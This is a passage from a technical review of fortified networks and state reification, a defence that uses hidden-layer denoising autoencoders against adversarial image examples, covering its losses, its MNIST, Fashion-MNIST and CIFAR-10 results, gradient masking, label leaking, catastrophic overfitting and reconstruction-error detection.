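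*A3T* (Erraqabi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) brought hidden states into adversarial training a few months before fortified networks did. The method attaches a discriminator to a hidden layer of a classifier and trains it to tell the hidden states of clean images from those of FGSM examples. The classifier learns to label both kinds of image correctly while fooling the discriminator. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, this raised accuracy on adversarial examples from 94.45% with adversarial training alone to 96.10%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.89% to 98.72%. Without adversarial training, the discriminator method reached 89.74% on adversarial examples. The experiments used only FGSM and one small network, which is not enough to rule out gradient masking. The discriminator also compares the two groups of hidden states as a whole, so an adversarial example need not end up near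 the hidden state of its own clean image.

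## April 2018: Denoising autoencoders move inside the network

Until 2018, denoising defences cleaned the image before it reached the classifier, and white-box attacks defeated them. Ladder networks denoised hidden states, but only during training. In April 2018, Lamb and colleagues proposed keeping denoising autoencoders between the layers permanently and training them on adversarial examples as well as random noise. They wanted a defence that anyone could add to an existing network and that would also flag inputs unlike the training data.

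Some evidence already suggested that random noise would not be enough. *Adversarial Ladder Networks* (2016) describes a ladder network that had a test error of only 0.51% but was not robust to adversarial examples. This evidence is not decisive, because the network did no denoising at test time.

### The fortified layer

In an ordinary network, layer k produces a hidden state hₖ, and layer k + 1 takes it as input. In a fortified network, layer k + 1 instead receives

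Dₖ(Eₖ(hₖ + nₖ))

Here nₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, Eₖ is the autoencoder's encoder and Dₖ is its decoder. The rest of the network's design is unchanged. Lamb and colleagues compared this to a Python decorator, which wraps a function and extends its behaviour without changing its code.

The autoencoder processes clean and adversarial inputs the same way, in one forward pass. A fortified layer therefore does not obstruct gradients the way Defense-GAN's search for each image can. Its noise makes the gradients slightly random, but an attacker can average them over several draws of the noise.

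### The four losses

The training loss is

L = L_c(y) + L_c(ỹ) + λ_rec Σₖ L_rec,k + λ_adv Σₖ L_adv,k

L_c(y) is the classification loss on clean inputs, and L_c(ỹ) is the same loss on adversarial inputs. Minimizing these two terms alone would be ordinary adversarial training on a mixture of both. The sums run over the fortified layers, and λ_rec and λ_adv weight the autoencoder terms.

The reconstruction loss is the usual loss of a denoising autoencoder, applied to a hidden state:

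L_rec,k = average of ‖Dₖ(Eₖ(hₖ + nₖ)) − hₖ‖²

The average is over the clean inputs in the batch. This term trains the autoencoder to leave clean hidden states almost unchanged and to remove small random noise added to them.

The adversarial reconstruction loss uses h̃ₖ, the hidden state that the adversarial version of the same input produces:

L_adv,k = average of ‖Dₖ(Eₖ(h̃ₖ + nₖ)) − hₖ‖²

The target is still hₖ, the clean hidden state without noise or perturbation, so the autoencoder has to undo the whole displacement from hₖ. If the target were h̃ₖ, the autoencoder would learn to preserve the effect of the attack. If it were the point on the manifold nearest to h̃ₖ, the autoencoder would learn to undo only the part of the attack that leads off the manifold.

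An example run in the documentation for Lamb and colleagues' code suggests that L_rec alone does not return the hidden states of adversarial inputs to their clean positions. The run used FGSM on MNIST, and its default settings appear to compute reconstruction losses from clean states only. For adversarial inputs, the autoencoder's output had a squared error of 2.27 relative to the clean state but only 0.52 relative to the adversarial state. These correspond to distances of about 1.5 and 0.7, so the output stayed roughly twice as close to the adversarial state as to the clean one. The network still classified about 99% of the adversarial images correctly, so its robustness in that run came from something other than the return of hidden states to their clean positions.

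### One training step

A training step on one batch goes as follows:

1. Run the clean batch through the whole network, autoencoders included. Keep the hidden state hₖ that enters each autoencoder, and compute L_c(y) and L_rec,k.
2. Attack the current network with FGSM or PGD, backpropagating through every layer and every autoencoder, to get an adversarial version of each input.
3. Run the adversarial batch through the network. This gives L_c(ỹ) and the hidden states h̃ₖ.
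4. Compare the autoencoder's output for each h̃ₖ with the hₖ of the same image from step 1. This gives L_adv,k.
5. Add up the four terms, backpropagate, and update the weights of the classifier and the autoencoders together.

When a network has more than one fortified layer, the "clean" state at a deeper layer is what the network computes from the clean image after applying the earlier autoencoders, so it may differ from the state the classifier would produce without autoencoders.

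Step 2 takes most of the computation. Lamb and colleagues reported that the autoencoders add relatively little computation to adversarial training. They also acknowledged that they had shown improvements only in combination with adversarial training.

During the joint update in step 5, the gradient of L_adv also flows into the layers below the autoencoders, where it favours weights that keep h̃ₖ close to hₖ before any denoising. Part of any gain may therefore come from steadier early layers, which leave the autoencoder less to correct. A3T had pursued a similar effect with a discriminator and no autoencoder. Higher robust accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether the early layers or the autoencoder are responsible.

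### Size, noise and placement

Every autoencoder had a single hidden layer with tied weights, so the decoder reused the transpose of the encoder's weight matrix. The convolutional autoencoders used 5×5 kernels with a stride of 1, so each number in the code depended on a 5×5 patch of the hidden state. A convolutional autoencoder of this kind is simpler than a GAN, but it is about the size of an ordinary convolutional layer. For example, a 5×5 convolution from 128 channels to a 64-channel code has 204,800 weights.

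Lamb and colleagues' main test classifier had three convolutional layers, with 64, 128 and 128 filters, and one fully connected layer. For white-box PGD, they fortified the first and last convolutional layers and set σ to 0.01. For white-box FGSM, they used one autoencoder, at the last fully connected layer. They set both λ_rec and λ_adv to 0.01 in all the white-box experiments.

A σ of 0.01 seems inconsistent with the plan to train with large noise to cover states far from the data. If activations are of order one, this noise reaches only states very close to the clean ones. Corrections for states further away have to come from L_adv, which trains the autoencoder only on the displacements that the training attack produces.

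The default settings in Lamb and colleagues' released code also differ from the published loss. The reconstruction weight is 1.0, a hundred times the published value, and the white-box script leaves out classification of clean examples unless the user asks for it. Anyone who runs the script with these defaults is therefore testing a somewhat different method.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and clean images produce only states on the first axis, so this axis is the data manifold. A clean image has the state (2, 0), and an attack moves it to (1.4, 0.8). The displacement is (−0.6, 0.8), with a squared length of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0.

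If the autoencoder projects every state onto the first axis, it turns (1.4, 0.8) into (1.4, 0), and the squared error falls from 1.0 to 0.36. The remaining error, (−0.6, 0), lies entirely along the manifold. A projection cannot remove it, because (1.4, 0) looks like a clean state.

Suppose the next layer computes the score z₁ − 2z₂ − 1.2 from the state z it receives, and a positive score means the correct class. The clean state scores 0.8. The attacked state scores 1.4 − 1.6 − 1.2 = −1.4 without the autoencoder, so the input is misclassified. The autoencoder raises the score to 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2, which restores the correct class.

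A white-box attacker responds by differentiating through the projection. The gradient of the score with respect to z is (1, −2). The projection's Jacobian has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the gradient with respect to the hidden state is (1, 0), which points along the manifold. The attacker again moves the state by a distance of 1, this time in the negative direction along the first axis, and reaches (1, 0), where the score is −0.2.

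The projection doesn't stop the attack, but it raises the minimum displacement needed to change the class from 0.36 to 0.8. The attacker changes pixels rather than hidden states, so the real benefit depends on how far the pixel budget can push the first coordinate. If the early layers amplify perturbations in that direction, the projection helps less.

L_adv requires more than a projection because its target is (2, 0). For example, r(h) = (h₁ + 0.75h₂, 0) sends (1.4, 0.8) to (2, 0) and leaves every state on the first axis unchanged, so without noise both reconstruction losses are zero for this attack.

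| Autoencoder | Output for (1.4, 0.8) | Squared error | Smallest displacement that changes the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.4, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Projection | (1.4, 0) | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| r(h) = (h₁ + 0.75h₂, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.64 |

The function with the lower loss is easier to attack than the projection. It raises the first coordinate when the second is positive, so an attacker can make the second coordinate negative and the autoencoder will push the first one down further. The gradient is now (1, 0.75), longer than before. Step 2 therefore has to run a new attack on the current network each time, because an attack on the new function would produce states below the axis, and L_adv would then penalise the function. For the same reason, a low L_adv is poor evidence of robustness unless the attack that produced it was strong.

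### Why hidden states instead of pixels

Lamb and colleagues argued that hidden states have a simpler statistical structure than images. They cited earlier experiments in which deeper layers appeared to flatten the data manifold, and suggested that states that lie off a flat manifold are easier to recognise and correct. A small autoencoder could then do what would require a large generative model in pixel space.

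Flatness helps because the best denoiser returns an average of possible clean points, which stays on the manifold if the manifold is flat but generally falls off it if the manifold is curved. For example, the average of points spread evenly over a two-radian arc of a circle lies at only 84% of the radius from the circle's centre. An autoencoder with one hidden layer can also represent a projection onto a plane quite easily, but it needs more units for a strongly curved surface.

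To test the idea, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST with autoencoders of different sizes, either on the pixels or on a hidden layer, and divided the reconstruction error on adversarial examples by the error on clean ones. As the autoencoder got smaller, this ratio stayed fairly constant on the hidden layer but fell rapidly on the pixels. So a small autoencoder could distinguish adversarial from clean hidden states, but not adversarial from clean images.

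This supports the claim about detection better than the claim about correction. A large reconstruction error means the autoencoder changed the state a lot or failed to reach the target, and neither implies that the output is close to the clean state. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, however, the hidden placement gave about two points higher accuracy under FGSM.

Lamb and colleagues also proposed using the reconstruction error to detect unusual inputs, whether or not an attacker is involved. They trained a recurrent network, with an autoencoder on its hidden states, to predict text one character at a time, then had it generate text from its own output. As the generated text became less like the training data, the error rose relative to its level on real text, by 3% after 50 characters, 12% after 180 and 34% after 300.

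Theory gives less support than these results do for using reconstruction error as an alarm. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, notes that the autoencoder's correction can vanish at a local minimum of the data density as well as at a peak. With one class at −1 and the other at +1, for instance, the best denoiser leaves 0 unchanged, so the reconstruction error is zero at the least likely point between them. That is also where one would expect the boundary between the classes, and where an attacker wants to move an input. Alain and Bengio had likewise argued against treating reconstruction error as a measure of how improbable a point is, and Lamb and colleagues acknowledged that it is only a heuristic. An attacker can also aim for a low error, as Carlini and Wagner did to get past MagNet's detectors.

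### Why more than one layer

Fortifying the deepest layer may be too late to correct an attack, although the same reasoning favours that layer because the manifold should be simplest there. Lamb and colleagues gave the extreme case of an autoencoder placed after the softmax, the final step that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. If an attack has changed the probabilities for two classes from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.95), the new vector is an ordinary prediction of the second class, and an autoencoder that receives only that vector has no basis for changing it. It could detect only combinations that never occur on clean data.

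In early layers, by contrast, the perturbation has not yet produced a convincing example of another class, but the hidden states are still nearly as complicated as images. Lamb and colleagues therefore recommended spreading several fortified layers through the network. They did not formally study the trade-off, and they only partly followed their own advice. They used two fortified layers for PGD but only one for FGSM, placed near the output and so close to the softmax case they had warned about.

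Denoising at several layers has an advantage over denoising at a single deep one. Liao and colleagues had found that a small error left after denoising an image can grow again as it passes through the classifier. A second autoencoder further along may correct an error that the first one missed. But it may also amplify the error, and the only way to find out is to attack the complete network.

### When adversarial examples lie on the manifold

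This approach assumes that attacks push inputs, or their hidden states, off the data manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) give a reason to expect this in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. If the data fill a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, many directions lead off the surface, and training on the data alone does little to constrain how the network classifies points there. They also prove that adversarial training in balls around the data is sample-inefficient, which makes learning the surface itself more attractive.

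But not all adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a problem in which the manifold is known exactly, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first released as *Adversarial Spheres*). The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere a point belongs to. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million test points.

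They attacked it with a version of PGD that returns to the sphere after each step by rescaling the point to its original length. Every point it visits is therefore a possible data point with the same correct label. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

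Gilmer and colleagues also proved that this is unavoidable for any classifier with a small error rate on these data. If a model classifies a fraction p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The set of errors that keeps furthest away from typical points is a cap around one pole. In high dimensions almost all of a sphere's area lies near the equator, so even a cap with a tiny share of the area has to reach nearly that far. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling the distance would mean cutting the error rate to about 1.7 in a million, some six thousand times lower.

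This is a serious objection to denoising, because a perfect projection onto the sphere would leave each of these adversarial examples unchanged. Moving the projection into a hidden layer would not help, because if an adversarial input is a possible data point, its hidden state at every layer is one that a possible data point would produce. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that on this problem there is no hope of finding a feature that shows an adversarial example has been tampered with, which would also rule out the alarm.

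Lamb and colleagues agreed that a network trained with L_rec alone could not protect against all adversarial examples. But they replied that L_adv also trains the autoencoder to move states that are hard to classify, even when those states are on the manifold.

The reply only partly works, as the two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the autoencoder receives (1.4, 0) equally often as the clean state of one image and as the attacked state of the image at (2, 0). L_rec is lowest when the output is (1.4, 0) and L_adv when it is (2, 0), so with equal weights the best compromise is (1.7, 0). If both images belong to the same class, this output does no harm and moves the attacked state away from the boundary. If they belong to different classes, no function of the hidden state can classify both correctly, because the layers below have already mapped them to the same point. Only those layers can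 fix this, through the gradients they receive from L_adv and L_c(ỹ).

Ordinary adversarial training also provides this kind of on-manifold protection. The reply therefore depends partly on adversarial training, the component whose contribution one would want to subtract.

The spheres, however, are about the least favourable case for a denoiser. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction, inwards or outwards, leads off it. If images occupy a much thinner region of pixel space, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell suppose, a denoiser has far more to remove. Networks also seem to be far from the bound on real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59, while an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error had an average distance to its errors of only 1.3. This leaves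 a lot of room to improve robustness without first reducing the error rate.

Even on the spheres, the bound only shows that some error on clean data implies errors nearby, so it does not apply to a classifier with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with squared activations that reached a perfect solution with 50 million training points. With a million, it also made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 decision coefficients were outside the correct range. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect robust classifier that needs only a modest amount of data. The classifier uses the fact that two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. On-manifold adversarial examples are therefore a fault of particular classifiers, and training can in principle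 remove them, though not by denoising alone.

### Could the network lower the loss by shrinking its hidden states?

Joint training also lets gradient descent reduce L_rec and L_adv by changing the hidden states that the autoencoder has to reconstruct, as well as by changing the autoencoder itself. This can be useful. Valpola (2014), in *From Neural PCA to Deep Unsupervised Learning*, introduced a denoising loss at every hidden layer partly to give layers far from the output their own training signal, and Rasmus and colleagues pointed out that such a loss trains the layers below to find cleaner features. The danger is that the hidden states become constant, which Rasmus and colleagues prevented by normalising each layer.

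A fortified network cannot make its hidden states constant, because it still has to classify, but it could lower the loss by shrinking them. No one reported this effect in these networks, but a calculation shows how it could work. If every hidden state in the example above is halved, the clean state becomes (1, 0) and the attacked one (0.7, 0.4). The squared error after projection falls by three quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09. If the next layer doubles its weights, its scores stay the same, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. Networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, can trade scale between layers in this way almost freely.

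The added noise limits how far this can go, because it does not shrink with the states. According to Rasmus and colleagues, the best denoiser for a Gaussian coordinate with variance s² multiplies the deviation from the mean by s²/(s² + σ²). The expected squared error is then s²σ²/(s² + σ²). With σ = 0.01, this error is about 0.0001 for both s = 1 and s = 0.1, so shrinking the states tenfold barely reduces the noise part of L_rec. The error drops noticeably, to 0.00005, only when s approaches 0.01, and by then the noise is as large as the signal and classification suffers. Until the noise matters, however, a tenfold reduction in scale would cut L_adv by a factor of about 100, and would do the same to the part of L_rec that arises because a small autoencoder cannot represent every clean state.

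The published weights of 0.01 create only a weak incentive to shrink the hidden states. The example run in Lamb and colleagues' released code used a weight of 1.0, and its adversarial reconstruction error of 2.27 and high accuracy show that the states did not collapse even then. Those figures would not reveal milder shrinkage, but dividing the reconstruction error by the squared length of the clean state would. In the MNIST experiment, the ratio of adversarial to clean error is more reliable than either error alone, because a change of scale that affects both mostly cancels out.

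The code has an option that blocks the reconstruction gradient before it reaches the classifier's weights, but both documented example runs leave it unblocked. In *State Reification Networks*, their slides for a 2019 follow-up, Lamb, Binas and colleagues list how hidden states change to make denoising easier as an open problem, and suggest that the representations may become more compressed. Blocking the gradient would stop the reconstruction loss from pushing hidden states to shrink, but it would also stop that loss from training the early layers to keep attacked states near clean ones.

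## The first tests, with single-step and short attacks

Lamb and colleagues tested fortified networks on three image benchmarks, and in every results table the fortified network beat their adversarially trained baseline. The gains ranged from less than one percentage point to four. Gains that small depend heavily on the baseline and the attack, and both had problems. In each experiment, Lamb and colleagues trained and tested with the same attack and settings, so each network was tested only on the kind of example it had been trained on.

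### MNIST

The main test was white-box FGSM on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 96.36 |
| Fortified, without L_adv | 96.46 |
| Fortified, both losses, leaky ReLU in the autoencoder | 97.69 |
| Fortified, both losses, tanh in the autoencoder | 97.97 |
| Adversarial training, leaky ReLU in all layers | 99.2 |

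Without L_adv, the fortified network correctly classified only ten more of the 10,000 test digits than a network with plain adversarial training. Adding L_adv raised accuracy by 1.23 percentage points, and changing the autoencoder's activation function from leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of removing them) to tanh raised it by another 0.28.

The last row comes from the caption of Lamb and colleagues' table. Using leaky ReLUs throughout the network, with no autoencoder, gained 2.84 points, compared with 1.61 for the best fortified network. They concluded that their baselines, and those in earlier work, had been too weak. They gave no result for a fortified network with leaky ReLUs in every layer, so it's unclear whether autoencoders would have improved the stronger baseline.

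Mądry and colleagues got the same 99.2% from an ordinary network on clean digits, while their PGD-trained network scored 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack. The leaky ReLU network loses almost nothing to perturbations of 0.3, so it is more likely to be defeating FGSM in particular than to be robust. If so, changing the activation function can move this score by more than the whole effect of fortification without making the network any safer.

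MNIST also makes it unusually easy for a defence to look robust, because methods too simple to work on photographs can protect against attacks there. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. An attack can raise a black pixel from 0 to only 0.3, which rounds back to 0.

The fortified network scored 98.34% under FGSM with a budget of 0.1, compared with the 96.10% reported for A3T. Under PGD at the same budget, it scored 98.09%, compared with 96.98% for adversarial training. Lamb and colleagues didn't say how many steps PGD took. Their baseline again looks low, because Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got 97.66% from plain PGD training at this test budget, under an attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

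### Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10

Fashion-MNIST replaces the digits with small grey pictures of clothing. Lamb and colleagues compared the fortified network with two baselines here:

| Network | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ReLU | 86.14 | 90.66 | 77.49 |
| Adversarial training, leaky ReLU | 89.10 | 88.80 | 77.90 |
| Fortified | 89.86 | 91.31 | 79.54 |

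Fortification gained 0.76, 0.65 and 1.64 points over the better baseline in each column. The PGD gain is the most interesting, because FGSM's peculiarities can't explain it.

Oddly, tripling the FGSM budget from 0.1 to 0.3 raised the fortified network's accuracy from 89.86% to 91.31%, and the ReLU baseline's by four and a half points. A single network's true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, since every perturbation allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.3. Although the two columns presumably come from separate networks, each trained at its own budget, a true robust accuracy of 91.31% would mean that the network trained at 0.3 also beat the one trained at 0.1 on the smaller budget. It is simpler to suppose that FGSM missed some adversarial examples.

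CIFAR-10 gives a cleaner comparison of where to put the autoencoder. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.03, the fortified network scored 81.80%. An autoencoder on the input, trained with its loss in the hidden states, scored 79.77%, and the baseline, a residual network from a public attack library, scored 79.34%. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points from sampling, so a two-point difference in FGSM accuracy is probably real. Accuracy can also vary between training runs, but Lamb and colleagues did not report that variation.

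FGSM accuracy may not be a meaningful measure of robustness here. Thermometer encoding scored 80.97% against FGSM in the same table, even though Athalye and colleagues had already cut its accuracy to 30% with BPDA.

The results at a budget of 0.3 are even harder to believe. Although the budget was ten times larger, the fortified network's accuracy fell by only 1.33 points, to 80.47%, and the baseline's rose slightly, to 79.57%. An attacker with that budget can turn every pixel value between 0.2 and 0.8 into the same mid-grey, which would wipe out most of the detail in many photographs. Accuracy that barely changes after such an increase is a warning sign of gradient masking, and both networks show this sign.

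### Black-box attacks and the check for masking

In the black-box test on MNIST, the attacker trained a substitute network on the target's predictions, starting with 150 test images and adding synthetic ones over six rounds. The attacker then used the substitute to generate FGSM examples and attacked the target with them. The baseline scored 93.83% and the fortified network 97.82%, the largest gain in the preprint.

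The extra layers alone account for 3.15 points of the 3.99-point gain, since a network with the autoencoder layers but neither L_rec nor L_adv scored 96.98%. That leaves 0.84 points for the two losses. This network is the closest the preprint comes to a capacity-matched baseline. The baseline used to calculate the gain was also nearly three points below the 96.54% and 96.68% that earlier work had reported for adversarial training.

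Lamb and colleagues argued that their fortified network did not rely on gradient masking, partly because it did about equally well under white-box and black-box attacks. On MNIST it scored 97.97% and 97.82%, respectively. Their baseline, however, scored 96.36% under the white-box attack and 93.83% under the black-box attack. If the budget was the same in both tests, the attacker did better with less knowledge of the network, which suggests gradient masking in the baseline.

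For their other check, they trained fortified networks on Fashion-MNIST against PGD for five epochs (passes through the training data) at each of several budgets. Accuracy collapsed when the budget was large enough. This is reasonable evidence against severe masking in those networks, but most of the published gains come from networks trained on FGSM rather than PGD.

### Label leaking

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and the resulting perturbation can reveal that label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples. It correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but 88.7% of FGSM images with a budget of 8/255, so the attack raised the network's accuracy. They called this effect label leaking.

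A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose a positive score w·x means class A and a negative one class B. FGSM subtracts ε·sign(w) from every image of class A and adds it to every image of class B. The perturbation depends only on the label, so a second classifier that has learned to recognise the pattern sign(w) can infer the label from the perturbation alone. In a deep network the gradient also varies with the image, but the perturbation can still contain some information about the label.

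The leak disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues replaced FGSM with a one-step attack that doesn't use the correct label. This attack pushes an image towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under attack. But stopping the leak did not make the network robust. A network trained on this attack scored 74.5% against it at a budget of 8/255, and 3.0% against a version with many small steps.

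Kurakin and colleagues also re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM. At a budget of 0.3, it classified 79 of the 10,000 test digits correctly when the attack used the correct label but incorrectly when it did not. Kurakin and colleagues considered this small compared with the number of errors the attack caused, but 0.79 points is about half of the 1.61 points that Lamb and colleagues gained at the same budget.

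### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on FGSM can also lose all its robustness to PGD while still resisting FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their plain FGSM training gave 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. Starting each training attack from a random point in the box raised the PGD figure to 44.01%, but a larger training step of 16/255 brought it back to zero, even with the random start.

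This fits Tramèr and colleagues' account of gradient masking, in which training weakens the attack instead of making the network robust. In their ImageNet experiments, the average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 in an ordinary network to 0.02 after single-step adversarial training. A cosine of 1 means the perturbations point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The weakened perturbations made on the adversarially trained network also caused only 36.4% error in an ordinary network of the same design, compared with 69.6% for perturbations made on the ordinary network itself.

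Lamb and colleagues start FGSM at the clean image, as Wong and colleagues did in their failed runs. Lamb and colleagues' networks were fairly small, but *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports catastrophic overfitting even in a convolutional network with a single layer and a few filters. It also finds that random starts do not reliably prevent the problem. Randomness inside the network may not help much either. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that randomly switching off units at intermediate layers during training did not cure the problem, although switching off input units sometimes did.

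The collapse can be very fast. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saw accuracy under ten-step PGD fall from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a rerun with more frequent measurements, the drop took 75 batches, while accuracy on clean images rose. The loss on the training attack hardly changed, so nothing in training reversed the change in the weights.

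Pan also found that a short PGD attack can miss the collapse. After the collapse, accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten steps still broke the network. Three such steps cannot reach the edge of an 8/255 box. PGD results reported without a step count, like those of Lamb and colleagues, are therefore hard to interpret.

Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting may be closely related. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, found that perturbations from collapsed networks carry patterns specific to each class, much like the triggers an attacker can plant in training data. They added a training term that pushed each perturbation away from its class average. With a budget of 16/255, this raised final accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0.00% to 33.99%. Accuracy under FGSM fell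 from 76.62% to 44.15%, which means much of the earlier FGSM score was an artefact.

Set beside networks whose PGD accuracy is known, the early CIFAR-10 scores look more like those of a collapsed network than a robust one:

| Network | Budget | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD training | 8/255 | 56.1 | 45.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, FGSM training after collapse | 16/255 | 76.6 | 0.0 |
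| Lamb and colleagues, baseline | 0.03 | 79.3 | – |
| Lamb and colleagues, fortified | 0.03 | 81.8 | – |
| Lamb and colleagues, fortified | 0.3 | 80.5 | – |

Given the resemblance, label leaking or catastrophic overfitting could explain these scores, but this hasn't been demonstrated. The networks differ in design and training, and the preprint has no PGD results for CIFAR-10, which would have been the obvious test. FGSM training also doesn't always fail. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, Wong and colleagues' version with random starts kept 88.77% accuracy under PGD, almost as much as the 89.90% from PGD training. Overfitting to FGSM can't explain the gains of one to two points in networks trained on PGD. Those gains are the better evidence for fortification, even though the attack may have been short.

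### Reconstruction error as an alarm

The autoencoders were also meant to flag suspicious inputs, and on MNIST the ratio of adversarial to clean reconstruction error had stayed high in hidden space even for small autoencoders. But a ratio of total errors is only partial evidence that detection works, because a detector needs a threshold and its accuracy depends on how much the individual errors of clean and adversarial inputs overlap.

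In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) left the classifier unchanged and trained autoencoders on hidden states from clean inputs, taken at the end of each block of layers. They passed each autoencoder's reconstruction error and the length of its internal code to a separate detector. Reconstruction error was much more useful than code length.

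The detector's performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 50%. On CIFAR-10 with a residual network, a detector trained only on clean data scored 97.2% for FGSM, 77.3% for PGD and 74.3% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. A detector trained with adversarial examples and the autoencoders' full codes scored at least 95% on all three.

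FGSM examples left the manifold of normal hidden states early, and the layer after the first block was the most informative. The states of stronger attacks stayed close to normal through several layers and became distinguishable only in the last ones. FGSM is therefore an easy case for a hidden-layer autoencoder, whether it is used for detection or denoising. With stronger attacks, the autoencoder may have nothing to correct until late in the network.

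None of these attacks was designed to evade detection. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, showed what can happen when an attack is. One of their detectors reconstructed the input image from the last hidden layer of a convolutional network and flagged the image if the reconstruction error exceeded that of 95% of clean images. Ordinary PGD on MNIST fooled the classifier every time, but the detector flagged every example.

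Qin and colleagues then alternated steps that pushed towards a misclassification with steps that reduced the reconstruction error, projecting the image back into the perturbation budget each time. When the attack targeted a chosen wrong class, 71.2% of attempts on MNIST now succeeded undetected, as did 99.3% on SVHN, a benchmark of photographed house numbers. Capsule networks, whose units output vectors instead of single numbers, did better, but 33.7% of attempts on MNIST and 79.2% on SVHN still went undetected. Some of the images that got past the capsule network had come to look like the target class, so failing to flag them was arguably correct.

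These detectors reconstructed pixels, so the percentages don't carry over to fortified layers, but the attack method does. A fortified layer's reconstruction error is differentiable, so an attacker can add it to the PGD objective. Lamb and colleagues called the error a reliable signal, but they had measured it only on attacks that didn't include it in their objective.

Researchers are still working on detection from hidden layers. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) reconstruct earlier hidden states from the last one, using networks trained only on clean data. Clean inputs tend to give similar errors at every layer, while several attacks produce much larger errors at one or a few layers, so their score rises both when the error is large and when it is concentrated. An attacker who knows the score can try to spread the error across layers. *GraphRectify* (2026), a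 method for transferring detectors between networks, includes attacks that aim to fool the classifier and the detector together, because many earlier detectors had failed once attackers took them into account.

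## Late 2018 to 2019: Longer attacks, matched baselines and ablations

The 2018 preprint had no PGD results on CIFAR-10, and in most of its tests the fortified network had more layers than the baseline. Lamb and colleagues addressed both problems in a revised paper submitted to the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and again in *State-Reification Networks*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2019. The new experiments are much better evidence, but they make the method look less general, because the gain falls from nine or ten points on a small network to about one on larger networks.

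### From fortified layers to state reification

ICLR rejected the revised paper. Its four reviewers gave it scores of 4, 5, 9 and 6, according to Ecosyste.ms' *ICLR2019 OpenReviewData*, a table of that year's review scores. The average of 6.00 was close to the borderline. Of 30 neighbouring submissions in the table with the same average, the conference accepted 17 and rejected 12.

For ICML, Lamb and colleagues broadened the idea and renamed it state reification. It means learning how hidden states are distributed on the training data and then moving unusual states towards that distribution. This can be done with a denoising autoencoder or with an attractor network, which is essentially a denoising autoencoder whose hidden layer feeds back into itself until its state settles. With symmetric weights and a suitable activation function, an attractor network always ends up at a fixed point or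 alternating between two states. Lamb and colleagues used attractor networks for short symbolic sequences and kept the simpler autoencoders for adversarial training, where they wanted to treat several layers at once.

The argument for the defence also changed. Adversarially trained networks are often far less robust on test images than on training images, and the ICML paper presents reification mainly as a remedy for this. If it works this way, it should narrow the gap between training and test accuracy under attack. The published tables contain only test accuracy, so readers can't tell from them whether reification narrowed the gap or improved accuracy on both sets.

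There is also some doubt about what exactly the networks learned to minimise. In the notation used for the preprint, the loss printed in the ICML paper is

L = L_c(y) + L_c(ỹ) + λ_rec Σₖ L_rec,k

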